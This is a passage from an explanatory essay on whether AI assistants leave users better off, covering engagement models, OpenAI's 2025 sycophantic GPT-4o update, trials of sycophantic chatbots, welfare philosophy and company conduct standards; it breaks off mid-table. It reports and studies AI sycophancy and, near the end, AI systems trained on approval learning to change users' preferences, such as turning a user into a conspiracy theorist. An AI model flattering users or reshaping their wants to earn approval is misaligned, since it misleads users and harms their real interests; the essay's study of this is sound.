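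They turn this into a mathematical model of someone scrolling through a feed of posts or videos. She has an impulsive side, which reacts to the item in front of her, and a reflective side, which cares about how she spends her evening. The model treats the reflective side's wishes as what she really wants. After each item, there is a chance *p* that the impulsive side takes her straight to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side gets a value *v* from each item while it is still interested, and after each item there is a chance *q* that it remains interested. Every item also costs her *W*, the value of what she could have done with the time. On average, this gives:

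net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The first part of each formula covers the items she wants to see, and the second covers those she sees only because she can't stop. The second part adds to the session's length but subtracts from the benefit.

In the invented cases below, *W* is 1 and *v* is 1.4, so each item she wants leaves her 0.4 better off and each one she doesn't want leaves her 1 worse off.

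| Version of the feed | Items she wants | Chance that impulse takes over | Items she sees | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Interesting for longer | 7 | 0 | 7 | 2.8 |
| Harder to stop | 5 | 1/2 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Even harder to stop | 5 | 2/3 | 7 | 0 |

The second and fourth versions both produce sessions of seven items, so a company that looks only at session length can't tell which is the best version for her and which is no better than staying away.

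If the company makes the feed any harder to stop than the last version, the user's reflective side expects a loss and she doesn't open it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only how hard the feed is to stop, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with zero net benefit. The company would see engagement rise steadily until its most engaged users suddenly quit. This could happen even if the company only wanted to make people happy, because it mistakes users' behaviour for their preferences.

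In practice, the same change can make a feed both harder to stop using and more enjoyable. In another example, engagement and benefit rise together for a while before they separate, so engagement is sometimes a good guide to benefit. The model is theoretical and doesn't show how common any of these cases is.

One reply is to rely on the reflective side's decisions, such as whether to open an app or keep paying for it. These are better evidence than session length, but they show only that someone expects to gain something. In the table, she would open both the first and third versions, although the third benefits her half as much.

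Unlike a feed, an assistant requires its user to write something to continue, but engagement is still an ambiguous sign of whether the assistant helps. A person who gets the right answer about her tax return in one message will leave sooner than someone who needs six, and she may come back less often if she has learned to do it herself.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI relied on signals of this kind when it released the flattering update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including the new training signal from users' ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

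OpenAI's favourable trial with a small group of users measured both preference and engagement, through their ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side and how they used the product. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI later wrote that trusting these users' reactions over its expert testers' doubts was "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

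OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is a failure of the third premise. The update sometimes encouraged impulsive actions, and someone about to resign in anger may give a thumbs-up to an answer that encourages him to do it. He rates the answer before he resigns, so the rating can't reflect how things turned out.

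User feedback also helped correct the mistake, as it was among the signals OpenAI monitored that weekend. A defender of user preference as a measure could say that the company had asked too few people for too short a time. That may be true of flattery obvious enough to notice in two days, but a milder version might have stayed in the product for months. The episode shows that ratings, direct comparisons and usage can all favour a system that its developer then considers unfit to keep. It doesn't show how much harm the update did, because OpenAI reported no measurements of its effects on users.

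As a remedy, OpenAI proposed giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction. One way to do this is to ask people to think ahead when they judge an answer, and some evidence suggests that this changes what they choose. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed people who give advice for a living, such as teachers and counsellors, several replies to posts about self-discipline. In one study, 49 raters ranked four replies to each post. Two had started as comments by people on Reddit and two as answers from GPT-4o, and an AI model had then edited all four.

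When the raters judged which reply was best overall, a Reddit comment that the AI had edited without human help came first. When they imagined the person following the advice for several months and ranked the replies by long-term benefit, GPT-4o's answer, edited in the same way, came first and the earlier winner fell to third. With so few raters, the change could be partly due to chance. The raters were also guessing about a stranger's future, so the second ranking shows a more considered preference but doesn't measure outcomes.

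People can also learn the consequences from experience. A programmer whose code crashes ten minutes after an assistant wrote it will soon trust that assistant less. This works when the consequence comes quickly and has an obvious cause. A person who gradually becomes less happy with her friends has little reason to suspect the assistant she talks to about them.

### Sycophancy over three weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues tested for an effect of this kind. The three-week trial described earlier was one of their five preregistered studies, which had 3,075 participants in total. They ran the studies between January and April 2026 using a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. They call the AI that supported the user's views sycophantic. Because ordinary models already tend to agree with their users, the team made the neutral version by having the model write a reply and then removing any validating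 language in a second step.

| Study | People | What they did | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | Rated the support they would want from an AI or from someone close to them | Wanted more emotional support (*d* = 0.77) and affirmation (*d* = 0.64) from people |
| 2 | 391 | Discussed a personal situation with the sycophantic or neutral AI | The sycophantic AI gave more emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and affirmation (*d* = 0.73) |
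| 3 | 592 | Did the same, then predicted how a talk with someone close would go | Sycophantic AI users expected to need more effort to be understood (*d* = 0.18) and felt they had already talked enough (*d* = 0.26) |
| 4 | 1,364 | Discussed personal dilemmas for three weeks, or had no AI | Sycophantic AI users were less satisfied with real social contact than neutral AI users (*d* = 0.20) |
| 5 | 500 | Tried three AIs and chose one to continue with | 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI |

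The first two studies suggest why people might like a sycophantic assistant. It gave them the kinds of support they mostly seek from friends and family. It was not clearly better than the neutral one at giving practical advice or new perspectives.

In the three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic AI reported feeling better and more understood straight after a conversation than people who used the neutral version. They also found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the AI's advice, but they were no more certain of their views. By the end of the trial, they were almost as willing to take a personal problem to the AI as to someone close to them. The gap between their willingness to do each was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale than in the neutral group (*d* = 0.19).

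These good feelings did not carry over into the rest of their lives. Users of the sycophantic AI felt no more understood by other people and were no more open to the possibility that they were wrong. Their emotional well-being was no different. They were slightly less satisfied with real social contact (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did (*d* = −0.03).

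Ibrahim and colleagues think that the sycophantic AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Users of the neutral AI felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the AI. Among users of the sycophantic AI, this gap was only 0.13 points, and the smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. Similarly, voters in Chen and colleagues' study judged unchanged models more harshly as better ones came along. But Ibrahim and colleagues' trial randomly assigned which AI people used, not how understood they felt. Someone having a bad month with her friends might report feeling less understood by them and enjoying their company less, without one causing the other.

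Another possibility is that the AI made the other people in the story look worse by taking the user's side. The team tested this in a further experiment with 1,099 people, and a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more. Twelve conversations could still have that effect.

The 0.19-point loss of satisfaction is small, equivalent to about one user in five giving a rating one point lower and the rest not changing. Social satisfaction was also an exploratory measure: the team had planned to record it, but not as one of the trial's four main outcomes. Of those four, only willingness to ask the AI for advice clearly differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The loss of satisfaction remained statistically significant after a correction for comparing several groups (*p* = 0.022), but it needs to be tested in a new trial with social satisfaction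 as the main outcome.

The team also chose topics where agreement was likely to have bad consequences, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. This was a sensible way to look for harm, but people who mostly ask an assistant for recipes or help with spreadsheets would probably be affected less. Three weeks is also short compared with how long people use these products, and nobody knows whether the effect would grow or fade with longer use.

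In the choice study, each person had a short conversation with each of the three unlabeled versions, in random order. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of people (95% confidence interval roughly 50% to 59%), compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to praise its objectivity.

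Different people took part in the two studies, so the results don't show that people choose the assistant that is worse for them. Participants in the trial did not choose their AI, and researchers did not follow up with the 500 people who did choose to see how they felt about their friends three weeks later. People who like a sycophantic assistant might be harmed by it more or less than average. The trial found no sign that the main effects were concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice, but the researchers did not ask participants which version they would have chosen. In a better design, researchers would ask everyone to choose a version and then assign the versions at random. They could then compare people who wanted the sycophantic AI and got it with people who wanted it and got the neutral one.

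Even if the loss were the same for the choosers, their choice might not be a mistake. Someone could reasonably accept slightly less enjoyable evenings with friends in return for feeling better after a dozen difficult conversations. But she would have to know she was making that trade, and the people in the choice study decided after exchanging three messages with each version.

The other remedy OpenAI proposed in 2025 was to let users choose among several default personalities. That would suit the many people who only want shorter answers or fewer emoji. But if users choose as these 500 people did, about half will pick the personality that agrees with them.

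## What it is to be better off, and who may judge

Whether the people who pick an agreeable assistant are making a mistake depends on what makes a person better off. Philosophers use the word *welfare* for how well a person's life goes for that person, and they look for what is good for her in itself. Money doesn't qualify, because it is only good for what she can do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed another approach, based on what people are able to do and be.

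Three invented cases bring out the differences.

A man whose father has died of a stroke asks an assistant whether his father would have lived if he had called an ambulance an hour earlier. The father probably would have. A comforting assistant tells the man that it would have made no difference, while an honest one tells him the truth and adds that many people miss the early signs. The man believes whichever answer he gets and never finds out more.

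A student in a compulsory statistics course could use either of two AI assistants. The first would do her assignments, and she would be content, pass and learn nothing. The second would make her work through the problems, and she would get the same mark and learn statistics but dislike every session.

A woman plans to spend her savings on opening a café. In one case, an AI assistant praises the plan, and the café fails within a year. In another, the assistant points out that the rent would take half her income. She is annoyed for a week, then finds a cheaper site and runs the café happily for years.

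### Happiness

According to hedonism, the best life for someone is the happiest one. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, points out that quenching a thirst, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy don't feel alike. He thinks they are alike in that people want them while having them. He calls this theory preference-hedonism and illustrates it with Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to a confused euphoria. According to preference-hedonism, the painful but clear state was better for him.

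Either way, only a person's experiences count. The bereaved man can't feel any difference between a true belief that the delay didn't matter and a false one, so the comforting assistant is better for him. The student is better off with the assistant that does her assignments, as long as she stays content. The café owner is better off with criticism, because years of enjoying her work outweigh a week of annoyance. So a hedonist need not favour whichever assistant makes people feel good during the conversation.

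The best-known objection is a thought experiment in Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), about a machine that can give people any experiences they like. Someone who plugs in floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs her outside. If only experiences mattered, she should plug in for life. Nozick expects most people to refuse, because they want to do things rather than just feel as if they were, be a certain kind of person, and be in contact with a reality that people didn't make.

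In 1989, he added an example closer to ordinary life. A man is proud of his art and loves his family, but critics secretly laugh at his work, his partner is having affairs and his children detest him. Few parents would want such a life for their children, however happy it felt.

Hedonists can reply that people may refuse the machine because they distrust it or are attached to the life they have. Someone who learned that her happy marriage had all taken place in the machine might well want to go back in. People can also want things that aren't good for them, so a wish for real friends doesn't prove that real friends make a life go better than convincing fakes. These replies weaken the machine example as evidence against hedonism, but they help less with the bereaved man, who keeps his own life and has one false belief. Anyone who thinks the lie still makes him worse off needs a theory on which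 more than experience counts.

### Getting what one wants

On desire theories, a person's life goes well if she gets what she wants, whether or not she knows it. Parfit argues that not every desire can count. Suppose he meets a stranger with a deadly illness, hopes the stranger recovers, and never hears of him again. The stranger's recovery wouldn't make Parfit's own life better. Parfit therefore considers a narrower version, the Success Theory, which counts only people's desires about their own lives. These usually include a desire not to be deceived. If the bereaved man wants the truth more than relief, the comforting assistant is worse for him even if he never discovers the lie.

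Judging how well off someone is by adding up her satisfied desires can give the wrong answer. Parfit imagines a drug that brings no pleasure but leaves someone with an intense desire for another dose every morning, which she can always satisfy. If each morning's desire has a strength of 10 and her wish not to be an addict has a strength of 1,000, the satisfied desires outweigh the frustrated one after 101 mornings, and the addiction counts as good for her. An assistant that made its users want to consult it every hour, and always answered, would score well for the same reason.

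Ignoring every desire that a person would rather not have doesn't work, because someone in agony would rather not have the desire for it to stop, and that desire obviously matters. Parfit's solution is to count only global desires, which are about a person's life as a whole or a large part of it. In the addict's case, what counts is that she would rather not be an addict. The student's case depends on what she wants from her education. The demanding assistant is better for her if she wants to understand evidence, and the other is better if statistics is just an obstacle on the way to a career in music.

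People also want things because they have the facts wrong. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make it worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, the same man with full knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no faults in his reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so those are good for Lonnie.

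Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, not for himself, because their needs differ. Lonnie-Plus already has full information, for example, so he has no use for more. This complicates the bereaved man's case. His informed self knows that an earlier call would probably have saved his father, and also knows how the man would take the news. That self might want the man to learn the truth, or might want to leave him in peace. In the second case, Railton's theory favours keeping the man ignorant, even though Railton designed it to correct for ignorance.

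Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that this method can explain what is good for someone in itself. His example is David, who is miserable abroad and doesn't know about a music festival near his flat. Observers can't tell whether an informed David would want the actual David to go unless they already know that music is good for him, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. And if full information would turn David into a music lover, it is unclear why that should matter to the actual David, who may feel nothing for music.

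Railton's partial answer is that people can often predict how one new fact would change a desire, as with Lonnie and the milk, and that many such steps might lead to full information. He concedes that this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result. People using assistants often need just one fact rather than full information, as the café owner only needed to hear about the rent.

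Someone could also know the facts and still want something pointless. Parfit uses John Rawls's example of a man who could make great progress in applied mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass. If informed desires determine what is good for people, counting grass is best for him. A defender of this view can say that no real person would want this, but Parfit thinks a theory should get imagined cases right too. The defender can also accept the conclusion, since it is the man's own life. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* objects more generally that desire theories get the explanation backwards, because people want friendship because it is valuable.

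### Goods that don't depend on wanting them

On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for a person whether or not she wants them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. The bad things include being deceived or manipulated. The honest assistant therefore does the bereaved man some good, and the demanding assistant does the student some good, whatever either of them wants. But a list can also include happiness, and then someone has to decide how many months of guilt would outweigh the good of a true belief.

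Suppose the student becomes an excellent statistician and hates every hour of it for forty years. Hedonists ask what good her knowledge has done her, and it is hard to name any. Parfit suggests a reply, without endorsing it, based on the idea that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. Knowledge without enjoyment may have little value, and so may enjoyment of something worthless, but knowledge that a person wants and enjoys may have a lot. On this composite view, neither assistant does much for the student, who needs one that gets her interested in statistics.

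### What a person is able to do

In 1984, income per person was $2,340 in South Africa and $360 in Sri Lanka, but life expectancy was 54 years in South Africa and 70 in Sri Lanka. Sen (1988), in *The Concept of Development*, uses such figures to argue that income is only a means to a good life. The same amount of food nourishes two people differently if their metabolisms differ. Similarly, the same clear explanation may teach one student but not another.

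Sen calls what a person does and is, such as being well nourished, her functionings. Her capability is the set of combinations of functionings that she could choose. Someone fasting and someone starving eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Sen counts this freedom as part of how well a person's life is going.

In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, relationships with others, and play. She thinks that a decent society must bring everyone up to a threshold in all ten, and that plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. She offers this as a theory of what justice requires, not as a full account of a good life.

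Nussbaum also notes that people usually acquire a skill by using it, so a student who never does problems won't learn to do them. But if the student could have used the demanding assistant and chose not to, she is more like the person fasting. Nussbaum would respect that choice in an adult but might not in a child, because she accepts compulsory education as preparation for adult freedom. On this approach, the same homework assistant could be acceptable for a university student and bad for a ten-year-old.

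The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* includes illiberalism and under-theorisation among the criticisms of Sen's version. It is hard to avoid both, because the approach leaves open which abilities matter if it has no list of capabilities, but anyone who writes a list can seem to impose a view of the good life on others. Nussbaum replies that her list gives people options they needn't use, and that she offers it as a proposal for debate. Someone still has to decide which abilities belong on the list, such as play, and which don't, such as Nussbaum's own example of whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head.

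### Where the theories agree

The table shows which assistant is better for each person on each theory.

| Theory | Bereaved man | Student | Café owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Comforting | Does her work | Critical |
| Desires about one's own life | Honest, if he wants the truth more than relief | Depends on what she wants from her education | Critical |
| Informed desires | Depends on what his informed self would want for him | Depends on what her informed self would want for her | Critical |
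| Objective list | Honest, unless peace of mind counts for more | Makes her work | Critical |
| Capabilities | Honest, because the truth gives him more to act on | Makes her work, especially if she is a child | Critical |

We can advise the café owner without settling what it is to be better off, because criticism makes her happier in the long run, gets her the café she wanted and leaves her with more options.

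Sen's method for comparing countries makes use of such agreement. If one option is at least as good as another in every respect that matters, and better in at least one, it ranks higher whatever weight each respect deserves. Suppose that researchers score three assistants from 0 to 10 on their users' mood and skill after a year:

| Assistant | Mood | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 5 |
| Q | 5 | 4 |
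| R | 4 | 8 |

P beats Q on both, so a hedonist and a list theorist can agree about those two. To compare P with R, someone has to weigh mood against skill. If skill gets a share *w* of the total weight and mood gets the rest:

score of P = 6(1 − *w*) + 5*w* = 6 − *w*

score of R = 4(1 − *w*) + 8*w* = 4 + 4*w*

R is ahead whenever *w* is above 0.4. People who give skill different weights between 0.5 and 0.9 can still agree that R is better. If their weights run from 0.3 to 0.6, they can't agree, and Sen would leave the pair unranked. The calculation assumes that a point of mood and a point of skill are on comparable scales, which is a judgement.

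Researchers also have to choose how to measure each outcome, and each theory suits a different instrument.

| Theory | Instrument | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Mood ratings several times a day | Falsehoods that feel fine |
| Desires about one's own life | Satisfaction with Life Scale | Desires that fail without the person knowing |
| Informed desires | Asking people later, with the facts in front of them, whether they would choose the same again | Facts that nobody told them, and how being told changed them |
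| Objective list | PERMA Profiler, with tests of knowledge and health | Goods that are not on the list |
| Capabilities | Tests of what people can do unaided, and questions about their options | Options that people have but never use or notice |

People completing the Satisfaction with Life Scale rate how far they agree with five statements, such as that their life is close to their ideal. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that theories based on life satisfaction are really global desire theories, because someone who judges her life as a whole compares it with what she wants from it. But the scale records whether she *thinks* she has what she wants. The bereaved man would probably score higher after the lie, even if he wants above all not to be deceived.

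The PERMA Profiler covers positive emotion, engagement (absorption in what one is doing), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. That includes more of what a list theorist cares about, but people still rate themselves. The student whose assistant did everything might truthfully report that she reaches her goals, and only a statistics test would show that she has learned nothing. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly ties the potential benefits for well-being to measures that are broad and fit the context.

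Informed desires are the hardest to measure. Railton points out that giving people the facts may change the desires that researchers wanted to observe. In an extreme case, researchers would have to tell the bereaved man the truth in order to ask whether he would rather not have known it.

### A mode for long-term well-being

Companies have to train their assistants to some standard before philosophers agree on one. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being instead of their immediate approval. This mode would be for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals. Companies would keep ordinary preference training for coding, summaries and search, where people can judge the results quickly.

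One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. It may be fine to reply once that the other person is probably just busy. If the AI repeats that reply over several weeks, it can help the user put off looking honestly at the situation, but someone rating a single answer would have no reason to mark it down.

Anderson and colleagues organise their proposal around three tensions. One is between immediate and long-term well-being. The new mode would aim for outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals, which researchers would have to measure days or weeks later. Another is between the user's interests and other people's. The mode would include limits on harm to others, and its developers would check whether it agrees with or criticises some groups more than others.

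They address the remaining tension, between choice and guidance, by letting the user pick a role for the assistant. A *concierge* does what she asks, a *collaborator* thinks the problem through with her, and a *coach* challenges her when it matters. If the assistant disagrees with her, it should briefly explain why, based on her own goals or the evidence, and she can overrule it or change its role.

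Developers could use several kinds of training signal. The cheapest is a score for each reply, based on features that psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping sympathy separate from agreement. Developers could also train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most expensive option is to follow up with users and reward the kinds of conversation that left them with less regret. Developers who used the cheap scores would still need to check them against what happens to people.

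Anderson and colleagues deliberately avoid committing to one theory of welfare. That works for the café owner, but the outcomes they want to improve include both less regret and more accurate beliefs. An honest answer would give the bereaved man a more accurate belief but also more regret, so the developers would have to decide which matters more, even if they called the goal "long-term well-being".

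Making the mode optional also creates a practical problem. The student might choose the coach in September and switch to the concierge the night before a deadline. People who prefer an agreeable assistant, as many did in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice study, may never turn on the coach, even if it would benefit them.

### Opportunity instead of welfare

Turning the mode on for everyone would solve that problem but could be criticized as paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Anderson and colleagues compare a trustworthy adviser to a parent who doesn't give in to every request for sweets, although most users of these assistants are adults. They respond to the criticism by letting users choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and leave when they like. They admit that defaults and labels would still influence people, and want someone to audit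 how these are chosen.

Even people who agree about what is good disagree about how far to promote it. Nussbaum reports that the philosopher Richard Arneson would let governments push citizens into healthy habits, while she and Sen would have governments only make sure that people are able to be healthy.

The economist Robert Sugden goes further in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), arguing that economists should judge arrangements by how much opportunity they give people to get whatever they might want, rather than by what is good for them. He sees no good reason to believe that people have consistent preferences underneath their mistakes. Many behavioural economists assume they do, and try to work out what people would choose without the mistakes. On Sunday the student may want to study, and on Monday she may want to be left alone, and neither wish has to be the real one. With more options,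 she is better placed to get whatever she turns out to want.

On this view, Lonnie-Plus has no authority over Lonnie. Unlike Nussbaum, Sugden doesn't sort options into central and trivial ones. He would have little reason to object to an optional coach, because it adds to what users can choose. He would have more reason to object if a company made the coach hard to switch off, or treated choosing the concierge as an error to correct.

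One difficulty is that people sometimes want fewer options, like the party guest who hopes the host will take the crisps away. A company could let the student lock the assistant into coach mode until her exam. The lock gives her an extra option on Sunday but removes one on Monday, so it is unclear whether she has more opportunities overall. Options also help only if people can recognise them. The bereaved man can't choose the truthful assistant if both present themselves as honest.

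Opportunity is easier to use for judging a whole product than a single reply. A company can offer every role and let people choose, but the assistant still has to answer someone who asks about her father's death and has never looked at the settings.

### The norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) offers a standard for such cases that doesn't depend on one user's preferences. It argues that an AI system in a particular role should meet the standards appropriate to that role, and that a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this, because raters who compare answers for preference training usually apply criteria that suit the task instead of reporting what they would want as users.

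This gives a clear answer in the student's case once we know the role. A tutor who does her assignments is a bad tutor, even if she is happy with him, but a research assistant she pays to run the statistics for her business can do the same work and be good at his job. A general-purpose assistant may be a tutor in one message and a research assistant in the next, and the request may look the same. The roles that Anderson and colleagues propose would help, because the user could say which one she wants.

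The norms of a role can also be wrong. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues ran a similar survey in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. An assistant that followed the medical norms of 1961 would have lied to cancer patients to comfort them. To criticise those norms, people had to appeal to something else, such as patients' welfare or their right to decide for themselves.

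Role norms are practical because researchers can read a conversation and check whether the AI followed them, without waiting to see what happens to the user. However, a tutor can do everything good tutors are supposed to do and still have a student who learns nothing.

### What the companies have published

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published a standard for their models' behaviour.

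OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which accompanied the February 2025 version, compares the models to a "high-integrity human assistant". OpenAI wants them to help users make their own best decisions and not to steer users with an agenda. Developers and users can override most of the document's guidelines, within limits that OpenAI sets. The February version also allows models to push back politely against a request that goes against the user's best interests, so OpenAI expects them to form some view of what those interests are. A revision in October 2025 added that models should support people's connections with the wider world, even if a user sees the assistant as a companion.

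In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic or moralising. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because they value the friendship and not because they feel compelled to. The constitution also rules out white lies, so Claude should not tell the bereaved man that the delay made no difference, but it may choose what to emphasise and how to put it.

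In a 2025 statement about its Copilot assistant, Microsoft said that it was not trying to maximise engagement or screen time and wanted AI that "gets you back to your life", according to eWeek's *Microsoft’s Copilot Fall Release Focuses on Human-Centered AI*. Its fullest standard is Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft focuses on human control and is meant to guide the development of models from 2027. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

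People can be in control of an assistant without being better off for using it. The student who has an assistant do all her assignments is fully in control, and so is the man who asks for comfort and gets it. Microsoft's emphasis on control would matter more if an assistant refused to stop or acted against instructions.

The documents of OpenAI and Anthropic bear more directly on the student, but they start from different ideas. OpenAI's emphasis on users' own decisions is closer to Sugden, although the best-interests clause goes beyond opportunity. Anthropic's constitution tests reliance on Claude by whether the person would endorse it on reflection, which resembles Railton's theory. Someone who only wants working code may be happy never to learn programming, but someone who has said she wants to improve her skills needs a different kind of help.

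These documents describe what the companies want and don't show how their models behave. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had begun collecting difficult prompts to test how well its models follow each principle.

Anthropic's test is also hard to apply during a conversation. Claude can ask the student whether she wants to learn statistics, but her answer at midnight before a deadline may not be the one she would give on reflection. She would have had time to reflect by the end of her degree, but by then three years with an assistant that did her work may have changed how much she cares about learning.

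## When an assistant changes what its user wants

After three years with an assistant that does her assignments, the statistics student may honestly say that she doesn't care about the subject and is glad she never had to struggle with it. If she had used the demanding assistant, she might have come to like statistics and been glad of that.

Assistant A does the user's work for her, and assistant B makes her do it herself. Suppose she could rate her life with A and her life with B from 0 to 10, once with the wants she would have after using A and once with the wants she would have after using B.

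| | Judged by her wants after A | Judged by her wants after B |
|---|---|---|
| Her life after A | 8 | 3 |
| Her life after B | 4 | 8 |

Each assistant is better by the wants she would have after using it. A survey can collect only the two 8s, because a student who has used A doesn't have the wants that go with B, so the assistants tie on satisfaction. If A's 8 were a 9, A would come out ahead, but a student who had used B would still think A much worse. A's maker could also raise its score by getting students to want less, without doing anything more for them. A randomised trial doesn't solve this problem, since it would measure both 8s accurately without showing which assistant is better.

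The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found the same difficulty with nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people's choices. Defenders of nudges often say that nudges make people better off in those people's own judgment. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, accepts this test for people who already know what they want or who struggle with self-control. But the test has no single answer when the nudge produces the later preference.

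The difficulty arises only if the user's wants change. The café owner wants a thriving café both before and after she talks to an assistant, so her later satisfaction is good evidence of which assistant served her better.

### Sour grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are unripe. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) uses the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that people have adjusted in this way to what they can get. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, but if satisfaction were all that mattered, keeping them from him would do him no harm.

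Sen objects to judging lives by satisfaction for a similar reason. People who have been poor for a long time may learn to expect little and report that they are content, so a survey can make their situation look better than it is.

The student may have lost interest in statistics in this way. A did her early assignments, so she couldn't follow the later lectures, and she decided the subject was dull. But she may also have come to love the free evenings A gave her. Elster's idea doesn't cover that case, because she came to want something she was given, rather than no longer wanting something she couldn't have.

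Adapting isn't always a mistake either. A runner with a ruined knee who learns to love swimming is better off than one who spends years missing running. *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational, and would tell the good ones from the bad by the person's own appraisal of them. The runner would probably approve of his new taste for swimming. This test may fail for the student, because A may have changed her appraisal too. She might now think it sensible to have dropped a dull subject, while the student who used B would be appalled by that choice.

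### Which self to ask

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats this as a general problem about decisions. His character Aneri has to choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She values directing her own work almost as much as conformity, and the police would give her very little freedom to direct her own work, so by her present values she would find the job frustrating. But people tend to take on the values of their workplace, and as an officer she would probably come to value conformity more. Police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now.

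Pettigrew's solution is to score each option by a weighted average of how her different selves would value it. Suppose conservation scores 7 and leaves her values as they are, while police work scores 4 by her present values and 7.5 by those of the officer she would become. If the officer's values get a share *w* of the weight:

score of police work = 4(1 − *w*) + 7.5*w* = 4 + 3.5*w*

Police work beats conservation only if *w* is above about 0.86, so Aneri should choose conservation unless her later self gets nearly all the weight. The calculation assumes that a 7 means the same to both selves, which is hard to establish.

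*Choosing for changing selves I*, a short account of the idea from Cardiff University, gives a person's future selves some weight in a decision because it affects them. Past selves may also get some weight if they made sacrifices that put the person where she is. Neither reason determines exactly how much weight to give.

Pettigrew's case of Deborah counts against giving all the weight to the later self, even though that self knows how things turned out. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty, but the risk would be gone in three months. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and value that child above any other she might have had. She would be sincerely glad she hadn't waited, and her gladness would involve no false beliefs, but it is a poor reason not to wait.

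Asking people beforehand has its own problem. L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if someone can learn what it is like only by having it, and it also changes what she cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that people facing such an experience might be happy with either choice, so their own judgement can't settle which is better.

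### Eight goals for an AI system

A further problem is that an AI system trained to satisfy people may learn to change what they want. Aneri's employers could make police work tie with conservation, at equal weights, by raising police work's score among officers to 10.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual model of a system that acts step by step, the system takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same step can get a different score depending on which θ is used to judge it.

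In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and would score each showing at −100. But one showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score each showing at +100. The table gives the totals for three showings, with doing nothing scored as 0.

| Wants used to judge | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
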